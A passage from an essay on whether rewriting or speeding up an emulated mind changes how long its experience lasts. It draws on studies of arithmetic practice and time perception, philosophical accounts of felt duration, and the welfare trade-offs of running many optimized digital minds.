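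A table of typed replies also has no entries for anything that might happen during the pause. To match an emulation that could hear a knock at any moment, it would need an entry for every possible series of inputs up to each tick. The machine would make 7.2 million lookups in an hour, one for each tick of the emulation. Even if the only input were a knock or its absence, the final tick would need 2^7,200,000 entries, a number with more than two million digits. Someone who measured experience in ticks, and who agreed with Finney that a change of index counts as much as a change in a brain, would say that the table's headache lasted the full hour. Someone who thinks pain requires different parts of a mind to affect one another would say that the headache never began, because 7.2 million lookups involve no more of that interaction than fifty do.

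## People who become faster through practice and repetition

Human brains also build lookup tables, though much smaller ones. Children first add 4 and 3 by counting, but after enough practice they answer 7 at once. If they have stopped counting, they are doing something like memoization, and they can tell us what the change was like.

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, studied this change in adults by giving them sums they had probably never seen before. In this task, called alphabet arithmetic, people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. That one is true because C comes two letters after A, while E + 5 = K is false because five letters after E is J. People typically said they counted through the alphabet, and their response times fit this. Each extra letter usually adds 400 to 500 milliseconds, on top of about a second for everything else.

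Each person practised adding 2, 3, 4 and 5 to each of ten letters. Every sum had a true and a false equation, which made 80 problems. People saw each problem six times a session for 12 sessions, so they answered 480 problems a session and saw each one 72 times in total.

Average times ranged from 4,285 milliseconds for the slowest problems down to 816, and most of the improvement came early. Logan described the times with a power function,

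T = a + bN^(−c)

where N is the number of times the person has seen the problem. For true equations that add 2, the best fit has a = 384, b = 2,052 and c = 0.317. This gives about 2.4 seconds the first time, 1.4 seconds the tenth time and 0.9 seconds the seventy-second.

In a thirteenth session, people worked on letters from the other half of the alphabet and became much slower. Each extra letter again added about 400 milliseconds, after adding almost nothing in the previous session. If practice had simply made them better at counting through the alphabet, the improvement should have carried over to the new letters. Logan concluded that they had memorized the answers to particular problems.

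His explanation, the instance theory, is that the brain stores a separate record every time someone solves a problem. When the problem comes up again, all of its records race against the counting procedure, and the person can answer as soon as either a record or the count finishes. The more records there are, the faster the fastest one is likely to be, but each new record helps less than the last. In Logan's simulations, counting still won 16 percent of the time when a problem came up for the 32nd time.

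In this theory, practice only adds records, and neither counting nor remembering has to get faster. Unlike HashLife, Logan's simulated people started counting and searching their memories at the same time on every trial. If real people do this too, someone who answers in 0.9 seconds may be doing more work in each moment than a beginner, even if she does less in total. We can't infer from a faster answer that her brain has become less busy.

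### Whether the counting disappears

Logan and Klapp reported in 1991 that over 12 sessions of alphabet arithmetic, eight people's counting time fell from 486 milliseconds per letter to 45. They thought 45 milliseconds was too short for anyone to be going through the letters. Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues repeated the training with 19 people and 25 sessions in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval*. The time per letter fell from 472 milliseconds to 163 after 12 sessions and 108 after 25.

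Even 108 milliseconds per letter may be too low, because people had started to solve problems that added 5 faster than problems that added 4. Without the problems that added 5, the final figure was 217 milliseconds per letter. People can recite the alphabet silently at about 115 to 125 milliseconds per letter, so they had plenty of time to count. When a second group practised adding numbers up to 6, the unusual speed-up appeared on problems that added 6 instead of 5. Thevenot and colleagues conclude that a minority of people deliberately memorized the longest problems, while the rest may have still mainly counted, but faster.

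People could also have produced these averages by remembering many of the answers. Without the fives, they began at 536 milliseconds per letter. Someone who still counted at that speed on two problems in five, and remembered the answers to the others, would average about 214 milliseconds. Thevenot and colleagues accept that people may mix the two methods. In similar experiments with invented arithmetic, the psychologist Timothy Rickard found that people had switched completely to memory by about the sixtieth time they saw a problem. Their times followed a power function within each method but not across the switch, which is evidence against Logan's version of the race.

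*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) combines the two explanations in a program that learns alphabet arithmetic. Its counting speeds up as it practises moving from each letter to the next, and it also stores answers. For each problem, it uses the method with the shorter predicted time. Like people, it memorizes the larger problems first. Both people and the program relied on memory more after practising with every other letter (A, C, E) than after practising with neighbouring letters. The program was still using both methods at the end of training.

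Researchers have a similar dispute about whether adults remember the answers to ordinary small sums or count very quickly. In 1972, Groen and Parkman found that each extra unit in the smaller number added about 400 milliseconds to a six-year-old's answer time but only 20 to an adult's. They suggested that adults remember the answer 95 percent of the time and count at a child's pace the other 5 percent, which gives an average of 20 milliseconds per unit. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* (2020), Thevenot and Barrouillet defend the view that adults count through small sums without noticing. In *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children* (2026), Andras and Macizo still describe the debate as heated.

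The two explanations correspond to different ways of speeding up an emulation. Remembering an answer removes the intermediate steps, as reading a stored result does in HashLife. Counting faster keeps the steps but takes less time to go through them, which is more like moving the emulation to a faster chip.

### What practised people notice

A beginner working out E + 5 can usually tell you that she went through F, G, H, I and J. With practice, the answer just comes to her. Logan suggests this is because she retrieves it from memory in a single step, with no intermediate stages that last long enough for her to observe. The automated-counting theory, as summarized by Université Grenoble Alpes, is that she still counts, but unconsciously, which creates an illusion of remembering. She would say the same thing in either case, so we can't tell from her report whether the steps are gone or she has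 stopped noticing them.

A practised person might also notice the steps and then forget them. Drivers sometimes pull away from a traffic light, change gear and reach full speed, then find that they can't remember doing any of it. Logan describes a 1975 study in which Kolers found that people remembered a text better if its letters were rearranged, for example with words printed backwards. As people became skilled at reading such texts, they remembered the texts less well.

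Logan thinks the brain stores no less on the ten-thousandth occasion than on the tenth, but that a single occasion is harder to pick out when there are many similar ones. If so, a person who can recall almost nothing of a practised activity may have had no less experience while doing it.

Asking a practised person afterwards how long an experience lasted is a risky way to measure it. Matthews and Meck's *Temporal Cognition*, a review of research on time perception, distinguishes judgements that people know they will have to make from judgements that take them by surprise. The surprise judgements seem to depend on what people can recall from the interval. Someone who has driven the same road for ten years may therefore judge the drive short because so little of it stands out in her memory, even if she lived through as much time as she did on her first trip.

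Still, practice probably removes some experiences. If a beginner hears the letters in her head and an expert doesn't, the expert's experience has lost something. But the expert's day is just as long. In Thevenot and colleagues' experiment, people took an average of 3.2 seconds to confirm a true equation in the first session and 1.5 seconds in the last. At those speeds, 480 alphabet problems take about 26 minutes at first and 12 minutes at the end, ignoring the pauses between them, so the expert has 14 more minutes for something else.

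A rewrite that keeps the same simulated hour and the same behaviour doesn't give an emulation spare time in this way. Any experience the rewrite removed would be lost without replacement.

### Why a repeated picture seems shorter

Other experiments measure how long things seem to last. People see the same picture several times in a row, then a different one, known as an oddball. The oddball tends to seem longer than the repeated pictures, even when the computer shows them all for the same length of time. The first picture in a series also tends to seem longer than its repetitions.

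Experimenters measure such an effect by showing people two pictures, varying how long one stays on the screen, and asking which lasted longer. They look for the duration at which people are equally likely to choose either picture. If a new picture shown for 450 milliseconds seems to last as long as a repeated one shown for 500, repetition has reduced the repeated picture's apparent duration by a tenth.

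People's judgements of duration can change without a general change in the speed of their experience. In *The Effect of Predictability on Subjective Duration* (2007), Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman tested whether time slows down for a moment when something new appears. They added a sound or a flicker to the oddball, the new item in a repeated series. If experience had slowed down like a film in slow motion, the sound should have seemed lower and the flicker slower. The oddball still seemed to last longer, but the perceived pitch and flicker rate didn't change.

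*Is Subjective Duration a Signature of Coding Efficiency?* (Eagleman and Pariyadath, 2009) suggests that a stimulus seems to last longer if the brain uses more energy to represent it. Neurons often respond less to something they have just responded to, which researchers call repetition suppression, so a repeated stimulus would seem shorter. The proposal would also explain why people judge large, bright, moving or flickering things to last longer than small, dim or still ones.

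Under the hypothesis, a picture seems to last less time when neurons spend less energy on representing it. A compiler that simplifies an emulation's arithmetic reduces the computer's electricity use, but the simulated neurons fire exactly as often as before, so the emulation's estimate of duration stays the same.

The connection between effort and duration in people is also less simple than the coding hypothesis implies. Matthews and Meck argue that many findings fit a different generalization, the processing principle, which holds that things seem to last longer when they are more vivid and easier to extract information from. Both accounts predict that a bright picture will seem to last longer, since it produces a stronger response and is also easier to see. But when something becomes easier to process because the brain has learned to handle it efficiently, the coding hypothesis predicts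 that it will seem shorter, and the processing principle predicts that it will seem longer.

Repeated pictures seem briefer, which appears to support the coding hypothesis, because a picture you have just seen should be easy to take in. But repetition may also make a picture less vivid, and it usually makes it less surprising. In 2015, Matthews separated some of these effects by changing how often repetitions occurred. The shortening was smaller when repetitions were common enough for people to expect them. This is a problem for the idea that predictable things seem brief because they take less effort, since an expected repetition is more predictable than an unexpected one and so should seem briefer.

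### The experience of duration and the duration of experience

Even if effort does affect judgements of duration, an experience that seems shorter may not be shorter. The philosopher Valtteri Arstila explains the difference in *Experience and the Pacemaker-Accumulator Model*, using a popular model of how people judge time. In this model, a pacemaker in the brain produces pulses, like a metronome. A switch lets the pulses through while an event lasts, and an accumulator counts them.

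Suppose the pacemaker normally produces ten pulses a second, so a two-second tone gives a count of 20. If paying closer attention raises the rate to twelve pulses a second, the same tone gives a count of 24, and the listener judges that it lasted 2.4 seconds, although her experience of it still lasted two seconds.

Arstila thinks the brain processes that produce an experience also produce the pulses, so anything that strengthens those processes can make an event seem longer. He cites an experiment in which Johnston, Arnold and Nishida showed people a flickering pattern in one part of their visual field. Afterwards, people misjudged how long things lasted in that part but not elsewhere. Their judgements of when those things appeared and disappeared didn't change, so the experience itself seems to have started and stopped at the usual times.

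Arstila assumes that the experience lasts as long as the neural process that produces it. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne have disputed the more general idea that the timing of experiences matches the timing of brain processes. If Arstila's assumption also applied to computers, an emulation's headache would last as long as the computer took to simulate it. Slowing the program down would then lengthen the headache, and removing operations would shorten it only if the program finished sooner. The experiments can't test the assumption, because nobody has run the same human brain process at two speeds with everything else unchanged.

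### A network that estimates how long a video lasts

*Activity in perceptual classification networks as a basis for human subjective time perception* (Warrick Roseboom and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that estimates duration without a pacemaker. The model uses an artificial network that recognizes objects in images. As the network processes a video, the activity in its layers changes from frame to frame. The model counts the large changes and converts the total into an estimate in seconds. Like people who watched the same videos, it gave longer estimates for walks through a busy city than for scenes in an office or café.

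Maxine Sherman and colleagues tested the idea on human brains in *Trial-by-trial predictions of subjective time from human brain activity* (2022). People in a scanner watched silent videos of up to 24 seconds and estimated how long each had lasted. The researchers could predict whether someone would overestimate or underestimate a video's length by counting large changes in the activity of the visual cortex. Changes in the areas that process sound and touch didn't predict these errors, although activity in all three areas could predict the video's actual length.

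If people judge duration this way, their estimates depend on how much their representation of the world changes, not on how many operations produce those changes. A compiler could therefore simplify the network's arithmetic without changing the model's estimate. Processing the frames twice as fast wouldn't change the estimate either.

Replacing the network with a smaller one could change the model's estimate of the video's length. The smaller network might name every object correctly, but its internal activity could change more or less than the original's from one frame to the next. Similarly, engineers who compressed an emulation's visual system might make its afternoons seem longer or shorter to it, even if it still recognized everything it saw. They could discover this by asking it, unless they had also built the replacement to reproduce the original's time estimates.

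### From a practised person to a rewritten mind

None of these experiments compares two procedures in a person while keeping everything else the same. Suppose researchers showed every alphabet problem for three seconds, then asked how long it had been on the screen. Someone who counted through the letters would be busy for most of that time, while someone who remembered the answer would have about two seconds left to think about something else or attend to the time. If their estimates differed, the cause might be their attention or their other thoughts, rather than how they reached the answer.

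Most time-perception experiments use intervals between a few hundred milliseconds and a few seconds. If a picture seems a tenth shorter in such an experiment, it is a large step to conclude that an hour-long headache would seem six minutes shorter, and a further step to conclude that it would actually be six minutes shorter.

The practice experiments give some support to the idea that changing a procedure can change an experience. When a person stops counting, she may no longer hear F, G and H in her head. But her behaviour also changes, because she answers sooner and no longer mentions those letters when she thinks aloud. A rewritten emulation is supposed to keep all of this behaviour unchanged. If engineers gave it a stored answer for E + 5 and changed nothing else, it would stop saying it had gone through the letters, and they would know their rewrite had failed.

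They could fix this by also storing the words "F, G, H, I, J" and the pauses between them. The emulation would then say the letters at the right speed and claim to have counted. People who have memorized the answer can't tell us whether the emulation would hear the letters in its head, because their own reports change when they stop counting.

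## How long the optimized mind's experience lasts, and what that means for its welfare

Neither an emulation's own reports nor experiments on people can tell us how long a rewritten mind's experience lasts. But we can compare the possible measures and see which of them give absurd answers in cases where we already have a firm opinion. There are four main candidates:

- **Operations.** The more basic actions the computer performs for a mind, the more time the mind lives through.
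- **Changes of mental state.** What counts is how often the mind passes from one mental state to another.
- **Clock time.** The experience lasts as long as a clock beside the computer shows.
- **Presented time.** What counts is how much time passes within the experience. If a mind hears a three-minute song at its normal tempo, that is three minutes, even if the computer gets through it in a second.

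To measure presented time, we have to add up what each moment presents as happening and leave out what the mind only remembers. As Mogensen points out in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), a minute of pain with a false memory of five more minutes is clearly not as bad as six minutes of pain.

Suppose an emulation runs at the speed of a brain in ticks of one millisecond, so that an hour contains 3.6 million ticks. To convert counts into times, let all the operations in the original hour count as 60 minutes, and let each tick count as one change of mental state. Suppose also that the emulation's only work is updating the neurons' voltages, and that any version that has experiences has the same ones as the original.

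| What the computer does | Operations | Changes of mental state | Clock time | Presented time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the original | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| Runs the original on a chip twice as fast | 60 min | 60 min | 30 min | 60 min |
| Updates each neuron with four operations instead of seven | 34 min | 60 min | 34 min | 60 min |
| Computes only every tenth tick | 6 min | 6 min | 6 min | 60 min |
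| Reads the whole hour as one stored result | almost 0 | 1 millisecond | almost 0 | 60 min |
| Copies recorded voltages into memory at the original speed | 9 min | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| Runs the network unfolded, without loops | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| Looks up 300 typed replies, with pauses | almost 0 | 0.3 seconds | 60 min | 60 min |

Presented time is 60 minutes in every row only on the assumption that the experience survives. If a recording feels nothing, every figure in its row should be zero. For someone who measures experience by presented time, the main question is therefore whether there is any experience at all.

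### Idle instructions and bigger steps

Suppose the emulation's owner adds nine idle instructions, each adding zero to some number, for every useful one. The emulation thinks and does exactly what it did before, but if operation count determines how long experience lasts, the owner has made its experience last ten times as long just by making its program less efficient.

Counting only the operations that affect the result would not exclude every useless one. An engineer could double a voltage and then halve it again, and deleting either instruction alone would change the result. To exclude such pairs, we could count the fewest operations that any program would need to do the same job. But the original program and its optimized rewrite do the same job, so they would get the same count. This measure therefore implies that optimizing never shortens an experience, which is the opposite of what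 the operation count was supposed to show.

The step count also depends on what the machine can do in one step. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved what is now called the linear speed-up theorem. Given a Turing machine with two or more tapes, we can build another that solves the same problem in any fixed fraction of the steps, such as a hundredth, plus some extra steps to read the input.

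The new machine divides the tape into blocks of, say, 60 cells, and has a separate symbol for everything a block could contain. In 60 steps, the old machine's head can't travel beyond the blocks next to its own, so the new machine only has to read the current block and its two neighbours, which takes four moves. Its table of rules already contains the outcome of the old machine's next 60 steps, and writing that outcome down takes at most two more moves. The new machine therefore does in at most six steps what the old one did in 60, but it has to be much bigger. If the old machine used two symbols, the new one needs 2^60, or about a billion billion, and an enormous table of rules.

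If we measure duration by counting operations, an hour-long headache would last about six minutes on the new machine, and bigger blocks could make it arbitrarily short. Yet the new tape would hold the same information after every six steps as the old tape held after every 60. Ordinary chips also combine operations on a small scale, with single instructions that add sixteen pairs of numbers at once.

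Counting physical events, such as transistors switching, would give a measure of duration that doesn't depend on how we describe the machine, but it could depend on which circuits the chip uses for addition. The simplest circuit carries digits one column at a time, as children do, while faster ones use extra transistors to work out the carries together. By this count, a chip with faster circuits could give the emulation a longer headache, even though it finished the same computation sooner.

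### Who decides which states are mental

Counting mental states avoids these problems if the states are things like hearing a knock or wondering who is at the door. Adding zero doesn't produce a new thought. The machine with bigger steps still has every thought that takes much longer than 60 of the old steps.

It is hard to say what counts as one mental state. If each tick counts as one, as in the table, an engineer could double the measured length of the emulation's experience by making each tick half as long. Counting longer states avoids this problem, but it is unclear where one ends and the next begins. Hearing a knock and wondering who is there might be one state, two or twenty.

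Computer science doesn't supply an answer. In *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, Percy (2024) explains why. To say which algorithm a physical system runs, we have to decide where the system ends, which of its features are inputs and outputs, and what their states mean. Suppose a blind user types a maths question into a laptop, and a robot reads the screen, does some further calculation and speaks the answer. We could describe this as one algorithm or as two, and Percy argues that the physical facts don't make either description more correct.

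For a laptop, the user's purposes can settle the matter. They can't settle it for a conscious mind, because an outsider could then change whether somebody was conscious by describing her differently, or lengthen her headache by dividing it into more states. Percy finds that no algorithm yet proposed as an account of consciousness completely avoids this problem, but doesn't think it is hopeless.

If we count a new state only when the experience changes, then a perfectly steady pain, with no thoughts alongside it, would be a single state whether it lasted a minute or a year.

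### Whether a fuller experience is a longer one

In a draft paper, *Subjective Duration* (2013), Geoffrey Lee argues against the idea that a mind that processes more information lives through more time. The idea can seem plausible because slow-motion film shows more detail per second than our eyes normally take in. Lee imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second tone sounds to Slowly the way a two-second tone sounds to Quickly, and neither of them is mistaken. One possible explanation is that their experiences differ in how densely they are packed with information.

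"Information" could mean how improbable the perceived scene is, how large the brain's representation of it is, how finely the senses separate events, or how many events they pick out. Lee doubts that any of these is the same as duration. Taking off your glasses or closing your eyes removes a lot of visual detail but doesn't make time speed up. Hearing separates events in time more finely than sight, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly for sounds. Most of these measures also apply only to perception, but a mind could presumably feel time pass while having only thoughts and pains.

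Lee's more general objection is that information might help a brain estimate duration without being what duration consists of. Similarly, a walker might use her tiredness to judge how far she has come, even though tiredness isn't what distance consists of. Lee points out that a creature could take in plenty of information and have no way of tracking time. Another creature might track time with dedicated circuits that didn't depend on the flow of information. The same objection applies to operations. Even if a mind used its own processing as a clock, that wouldn't make the amount of processing the length of its experience.

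Lee prefers a more radical view, on which the stream of consciousness is a series of "atoms", experiences that have no shorter experiences as parts. When you hear one note after another, a single atom presents both notes and their order. He allows that an atom takes some time to occur. In *Experience and Time*, Builes and Impagnatiello reject the popular view that our most basic experiences are extended in time. They think this view makes experience depend on the future in an implausible way.

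If only atoms have a felt duration, long experiences don't have one of their own. Suppose Quickly and Slowly each spend five minutes in steady, equally intense pain. The pains match at every moment, so Lee concludes that the pains themselves don't differ in any relevant way, although time passes faster for Quickly. Similarly, we can match every moment of a five-minute pain with the moment three times as late in a fifteen-minute pain. Lee thinks the nearest thing a long pain has to a felt duration is how long it seems in retrospect.

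Lee admits that this conflicts with common sense. If a doctor promised to make a pain seem short once it was over, you would hardly dread it less. A pain's apparent length may also change as you think back on it, and someone in agony might have no impression of how long it lasts. Lee accepts these consequences and recognizes that they are a problem for almost every ethical theory, since almost all require comparing amounts of pain.

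If he is right, a rewritten emulation's headache is as long as the original's in the only sense available, because it seems as long afterwards. But engineers could create the same impression by inserting a memory of an hour's pain, so apparent length is a poor guide to welfare. I also think matching moments proves less than it seems to. If we stretch the scale, a five-metre rope matches a fifteen-metre rope of the same thickness point for point, but the longer one still contains more rope.

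### Experience that comes in units

Experience might supply its own units of felt duration, as Carla Merino-Rajme proposed in *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration* (2014). She calls each unit a quantum, a brief stretch of experience that feels tightly unified, like hearing the "ding-dong" of a doorbell or seeing a dancer leap.

Merino-Rajme's short account of the theory for the blog *Featured Philosop-her* (2015) begins with a party. After three hours, you feel as if you have only just arrived. Yet nobody seemed to speak unusually fast, and a glass of wine seemed to fall to the carpet at normal speed. Forgetting most of the evening can't be the explanation, because you would have forgotten about as much of a duller party, which would have felt longer. Merino-Rajme suggests that the mind keeps a rough count of its quanta but counts only those it notices. At a good party, your attention is elsewhere,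 so you count too few and the evening seems short.

The number of quanta of experience a mind has matters more here than the number it counts, since a guest who feels that a party was two hours shorter than it was hasn't missed two hours of it. Some evidence suggests that experience comes in such units. Mogensen describes an experiment by Michael Herzog and colleagues, in which people watched a stream of vertical lines that contained small shifts in opposite directions. Two opposite shifts cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But with shifts at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only those at 0 and 330 cancelled, although those at 330 and 490 were closer together. This suggests that visual experience updates in separate windows of about 450 milliseconds.

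If each window were a quantum, an emulated hour would contain 8,000 quanta of 450 ticks each. Adding idle instructions or splitting each tick in half wouldn't add quanta. A rewrite could even skip ticks without removing any quanta, as long as enough ticks remained to produce each one. Quanta are therefore a much better unit than operations, if the mind has them.

Some minds might not have experiences made up of quanta. Mogensen points out that if a mind's experience were continuous, it would have no number of quanta, or infinitely many, or one for each unbroken period of consciousness. If each unbroken period counted as one quantum, eight unbroken hours of pain would be no worse for the mind than a second. Merino-Rajme herself no longer relies on quanta alone. In *The Fragmentation of Felt Time* (2022), she considers an hour-long train ride that feels like twenty minutes to someone absorbed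 in an hour-long song, even though the song doesn't sound compressed. She suggests that absorption places the song on a separate branch of the mind's timeline, and she leaves open whether we experience long durations in units.

### One life at several speeds

Mogensen thinks we have no good reason to believe that a pain is worse for someone because it feels longer, if its intensity and its length by the clock stay the same. He argues that neither of the most plausible accounts of felt duration makes it important.

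On one theory, from Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips, time seems to slow down in accidents because people's thoughts speed up compared with events outside. For example, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that five minutes passed before the car stopped, though it took a few seconds. Mogensen accepts that faster thoughts might make a pain more intense, but he can't see why their speed should matter in itself.

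The other theory is that an experience feels longer when it contains more quanta. Perhaps a mind with shorter quanta feels brief peaks of pain that a mind with longer quanta would average out. Feeling those peaks would make the pain worse overall if badness rose faster than intensity. If badness were the square of intensity, for example, two moments of pain at intensities 2 and 8 would have a total badness of 68, while two moments at the average intensity of 5 would have 50. But a steady pain has no peaks, so extra quanta wouldn't make it worse in this way.

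Pain might also come in flashes, with gaps of unconsciousness that nobody notices. Extra flashes would then fill more of each second with pain. If a flash lasts 10 milliseconds and a gap lasts 40, closing the gaps would make the pain five times as bad, and speeding up further couldn't make it worse. Mogensen notes that on this account the pain is worse only because it fills more clock time, so the account doesn't show that felt duration matters in itself.

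Many people think digital minds provide a better argument for felt duration, and Mogensen tests that argument with the case of Simone. Probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. Engineers then simulate her whole life several times, running the same computations at different clock speeds. One simulation takes less than an hour, while another takes decades. Assuming the simulations are conscious, each life feels the same, so it is natural to conclude that each is equally good for the person who lives it and that clock time is irrelevant.

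One could argue for that conclusion by saying that experiences nobody can tell apart must be equally good or bad. But to call two lives indistinguishable, we first have to decide which moments in each to compare. If we compare them at the same clock time after birth, the lives are easy to tell apart, because ten minutes in, one Simone may be middle-aged while the other is a newborn. If we match moments by felt time instead, we have already assumed that felt time is what matters.

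We might instead call two experiences indistinguishable if there is any way of matching their moments that leaves no noticeable difference. Mogensen replies by comparing two cases in which a mind with almost no memory feels the same constant pain, for one second in the first case and two seconds in the second. Matching each time t in the shorter pain with time 2t in the longer one leaves no noticeable difference at any moment, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

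This reply succeeds against the general principle, but it may not apply to Simone. The mind with the two-second pain runs at the same normal speed as the mind with the one-second pain, so on a computer its constant pain would take 2,000 ticks instead of 1,000. Someone could think that the extra ticks make the pain worse and still deny that running 1,000 ticks at half speed makes it worse.

The other argument for treating Simone's lives alike is that they involve the same computation. If a mind is just a series of computational steps, however long each one takes, its speed can't affect its welfare. Mogensen answers that leaving out time is a well-known limitation of the standard model of computation, so it doesn't show that time is irrelevant to minds. Experience unfolds in time, so we should expect a model without time to be incomplete.

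That is a reason not to rule out clock time, but it doesn't show that clock time matters. A model of how someone catches a ball has to include timing because her hand and the ball must arrive together. In Simone's case, the simulated ball slows down along with her hand, so their relative timing stays the same. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis that defends felt duration, argues that her experience must slow down too, because otherwise she could experience a conversation before it took place. This supports the claim that presented time and clock time can differ, but we still need a reason to care about presented time.

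A reader of *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of his argument, raised a more awkward objection. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between bursts of signals without slowing the signals themselves. The reader thought this wait mattered no more than a period of unconsciousness. If so, a slower simulation contains the same amount of pain, measured in objective time, with longer gaps. Mogensen could reply that an experience might persist between updates, as the picture on a liquid-crystal screen does.

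### What changes when the algorithm differs

Simone's simulations all perform the same computation, but a rewritten Simone performs a different one, so we can't use the argument from identical computation to conclude that she has the same experience. Someone could accept that changing the simulation's speed makes no difference to Simone and still believe that removing steps shortens her life.

By clock time, a rewrite shortens Simone's life only if the program finishes sooner. Slowing it to the original's speed would remove the difference, provided her experience continues while the computer waits. Suppose the computer finishes each tick's work in a tenth of a millisecond and then waits for the rest of the millisecond. If her experience continues during the wait, Simone has a headache for the full hour. If she feels pain only while the computer is working, she has six minutes of it, spread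 across the hour in 3.6 million bursts.

The argument from indistinguishability is stronger, at least when the rewrite keeps every neuron's voltage on every tick. We can then match the two programs tick by tick, and Simone could notice no difference. But this assumes that the rewritten Simone has experiences.

### Ten minds for the price of one

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, take the view of time that Mogensen rejects. They expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times as fast as people, given enough hardware. If a mind experiences thousands of years in one calendar year, they think its gain from living longer should be measured in the years it experiences. Running a mind twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware, and more than that near the limits of technology.

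*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also argues that digital minds could need little energy to stay alive. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful argument for giving it to the digital minds when energy was scarce. *Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"*, a forum post, objects that the paper conflates the claim that each digital mind might gain more from resources than a person would with the claim that digital minds might greatly outnumber people.

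A better algorithm could reduce the cost further. Suppose a computer can run one emulation at the speed of a brain, and a rewrite removes nine tenths of the operations but none of the ticks. The same computer can now run ten emulations at the old speed, or one emulation ten times as fast. If the rewritten minds have experiences, each hour on the clock produces the following amounts of life:

| What the computer runs | Hours by operations | Hours by mental states | Hours by clock time | Hours by presented time |
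|---|---|---|---|---|
| One original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rewritten mind at the old speed, with the rest of the computer idle | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten rewritten minds at the old speed | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One rewritten mind at ten times the speed | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Measured by operations, replacing one mind with ten optimized ones adds no experience, because the computer does the same amount of work. Measured by presented time, there is ten times as much experience. Measured by clock time, the gain depends on whether the owner uses the saved computation to run more minds or to run them faster.

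But the rewritten minds might have no experiences. Let p be the chance that they do, assuming that the original did. By presented time, ten rewritten minds then produce an expected 10p hours of life for every hour from the original, so replacing the original increases the expected amount of life if

10p > 1, that is, if p > 10%.

More generally, if a rewrite lets n minds run instead of one, the break-even point is 1/n. Doubts about whether the original was conscious don't change the break-even point, because they reduce both sides of the comparison equally.

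Doubts about the measure affect how high p, the probability that the ten minds have experiences, must be for us to expect a gain. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that presented time is the right measure and a 40 percent chance that the operation count is. If the ten minds have experiences, the expected amount is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 hours, compared with one hour for the original, so p has to be above about 16 percent. Someone who is certain that the operation count is the right measure should never expect a gain, since the ten minds together have at most as much experience as the original.

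The expected amount also doesn't show how much depends on a single guess. If p is 50 percent, there is an even chance of ten hours of life or none, and running more copies doesn't spread the risk because all ten minds run the same program. Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise in a similar situation, where people and digital minds compete for resources, because a small share for people would take very little from the digital minds. An owner with a hundred computers could likewise keep ten of them for original emulations, which would give up a tenth of the possible gain and guarantee that ten minds kept whatever experience they had.

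The emulation might see the matter differently from its owner. If the owner rewrites it and uses the savings to run nine strangers, it risks losing all its experience and gains nothing. If the owner instead runs it ten times as fast, it gets ten times as much presented time. Shulman and Bostrom note that this kind of benefit is especially relevant to people who think morality is about helping those who already exist rather than creating more happy people.

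### Minds that suffer

If the emulation's life is miserable, running ten rewritten copies increases the expected misery whenever p is above 10 percent. But a rewrite doesn't have to lead to more minds. Suppose a firm needs one emulation's work, and the emulation has a headache all day. If the firm rewrites it and still runs only one, there will be no more pain than before, and perhaps none. If lower costs lead the firm to run three, the expected pain rises when p is above a third.

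A low p is therefore a reason to rewrite minds that suffer and to leave happy ones as they are. Owners may be tempted to choose whichever estimate of p serves their interests. A company that sold happy digital lives would want customers to think p was close to 100 percent, while a company with miserable digital workers would want everyone to think it was close to zero, even if both used the same compiler.

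People also disagree about how to weigh happy minds against suffering ones. Shulman and Bostrom discuss views on which we have strong reasons to avoid creating terrible lives but no reason to create good ones. On such views, creating nine extra miserable minds is a serious harm, while creating nine extra happy ones adds nothing. Shulman and Bostrom think that people with very different values could agree on measures to prevent the "ultra-efficient production of disvalue", even if those measures somewhat disadvantage humans. A more efficient algorithm for a mind in pain could be a step towards that kind of production.

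### Who gains from optimizing

A firm that kept the original program as a precaution would pay ten times as much for computing as its competitors and get no better work from its emulation.

Even an owner who cared only about the minds' welfare could optimize them too far. Suppose each rewrite makes room for ten times as many minds and has a 50 percent chance of preserving their experience. Each rewrite then multiplies the expected amount of life by five. After three rewrites, the computer runs 1,000 minds and the expected amount of life is 125 times the original, but there is a seven in eight chance that none of the minds feels anything. If the savings continued for ten rewrites, the expected amount would be almost ten million times the original, but the chance that any experience remained would be only 1 in 1,024. Anyone who would stop earlier has to reject either the 50 percent estimates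 or the rule of always maximizing the expected amount of life.

A government could try to change these incentives by paying owners for the experience their minds have, but owners would optimize for whatever it measured. Owners paid by the operation could add idle instructions, and those paid by the tick could shorten the ticks. Paying by clock time would reward running minds slowly, with long waits in between, and paying by the mind's own account of its day would reward editing its memory. Simon Knutsson discusses a similar problem with hardware designed to produce as many just noticeable differences in pleasure or pain as possible per joule. Such a machine might strike us as having cheated, because it could achieve an enormous score without seeming to suffer especially severely.
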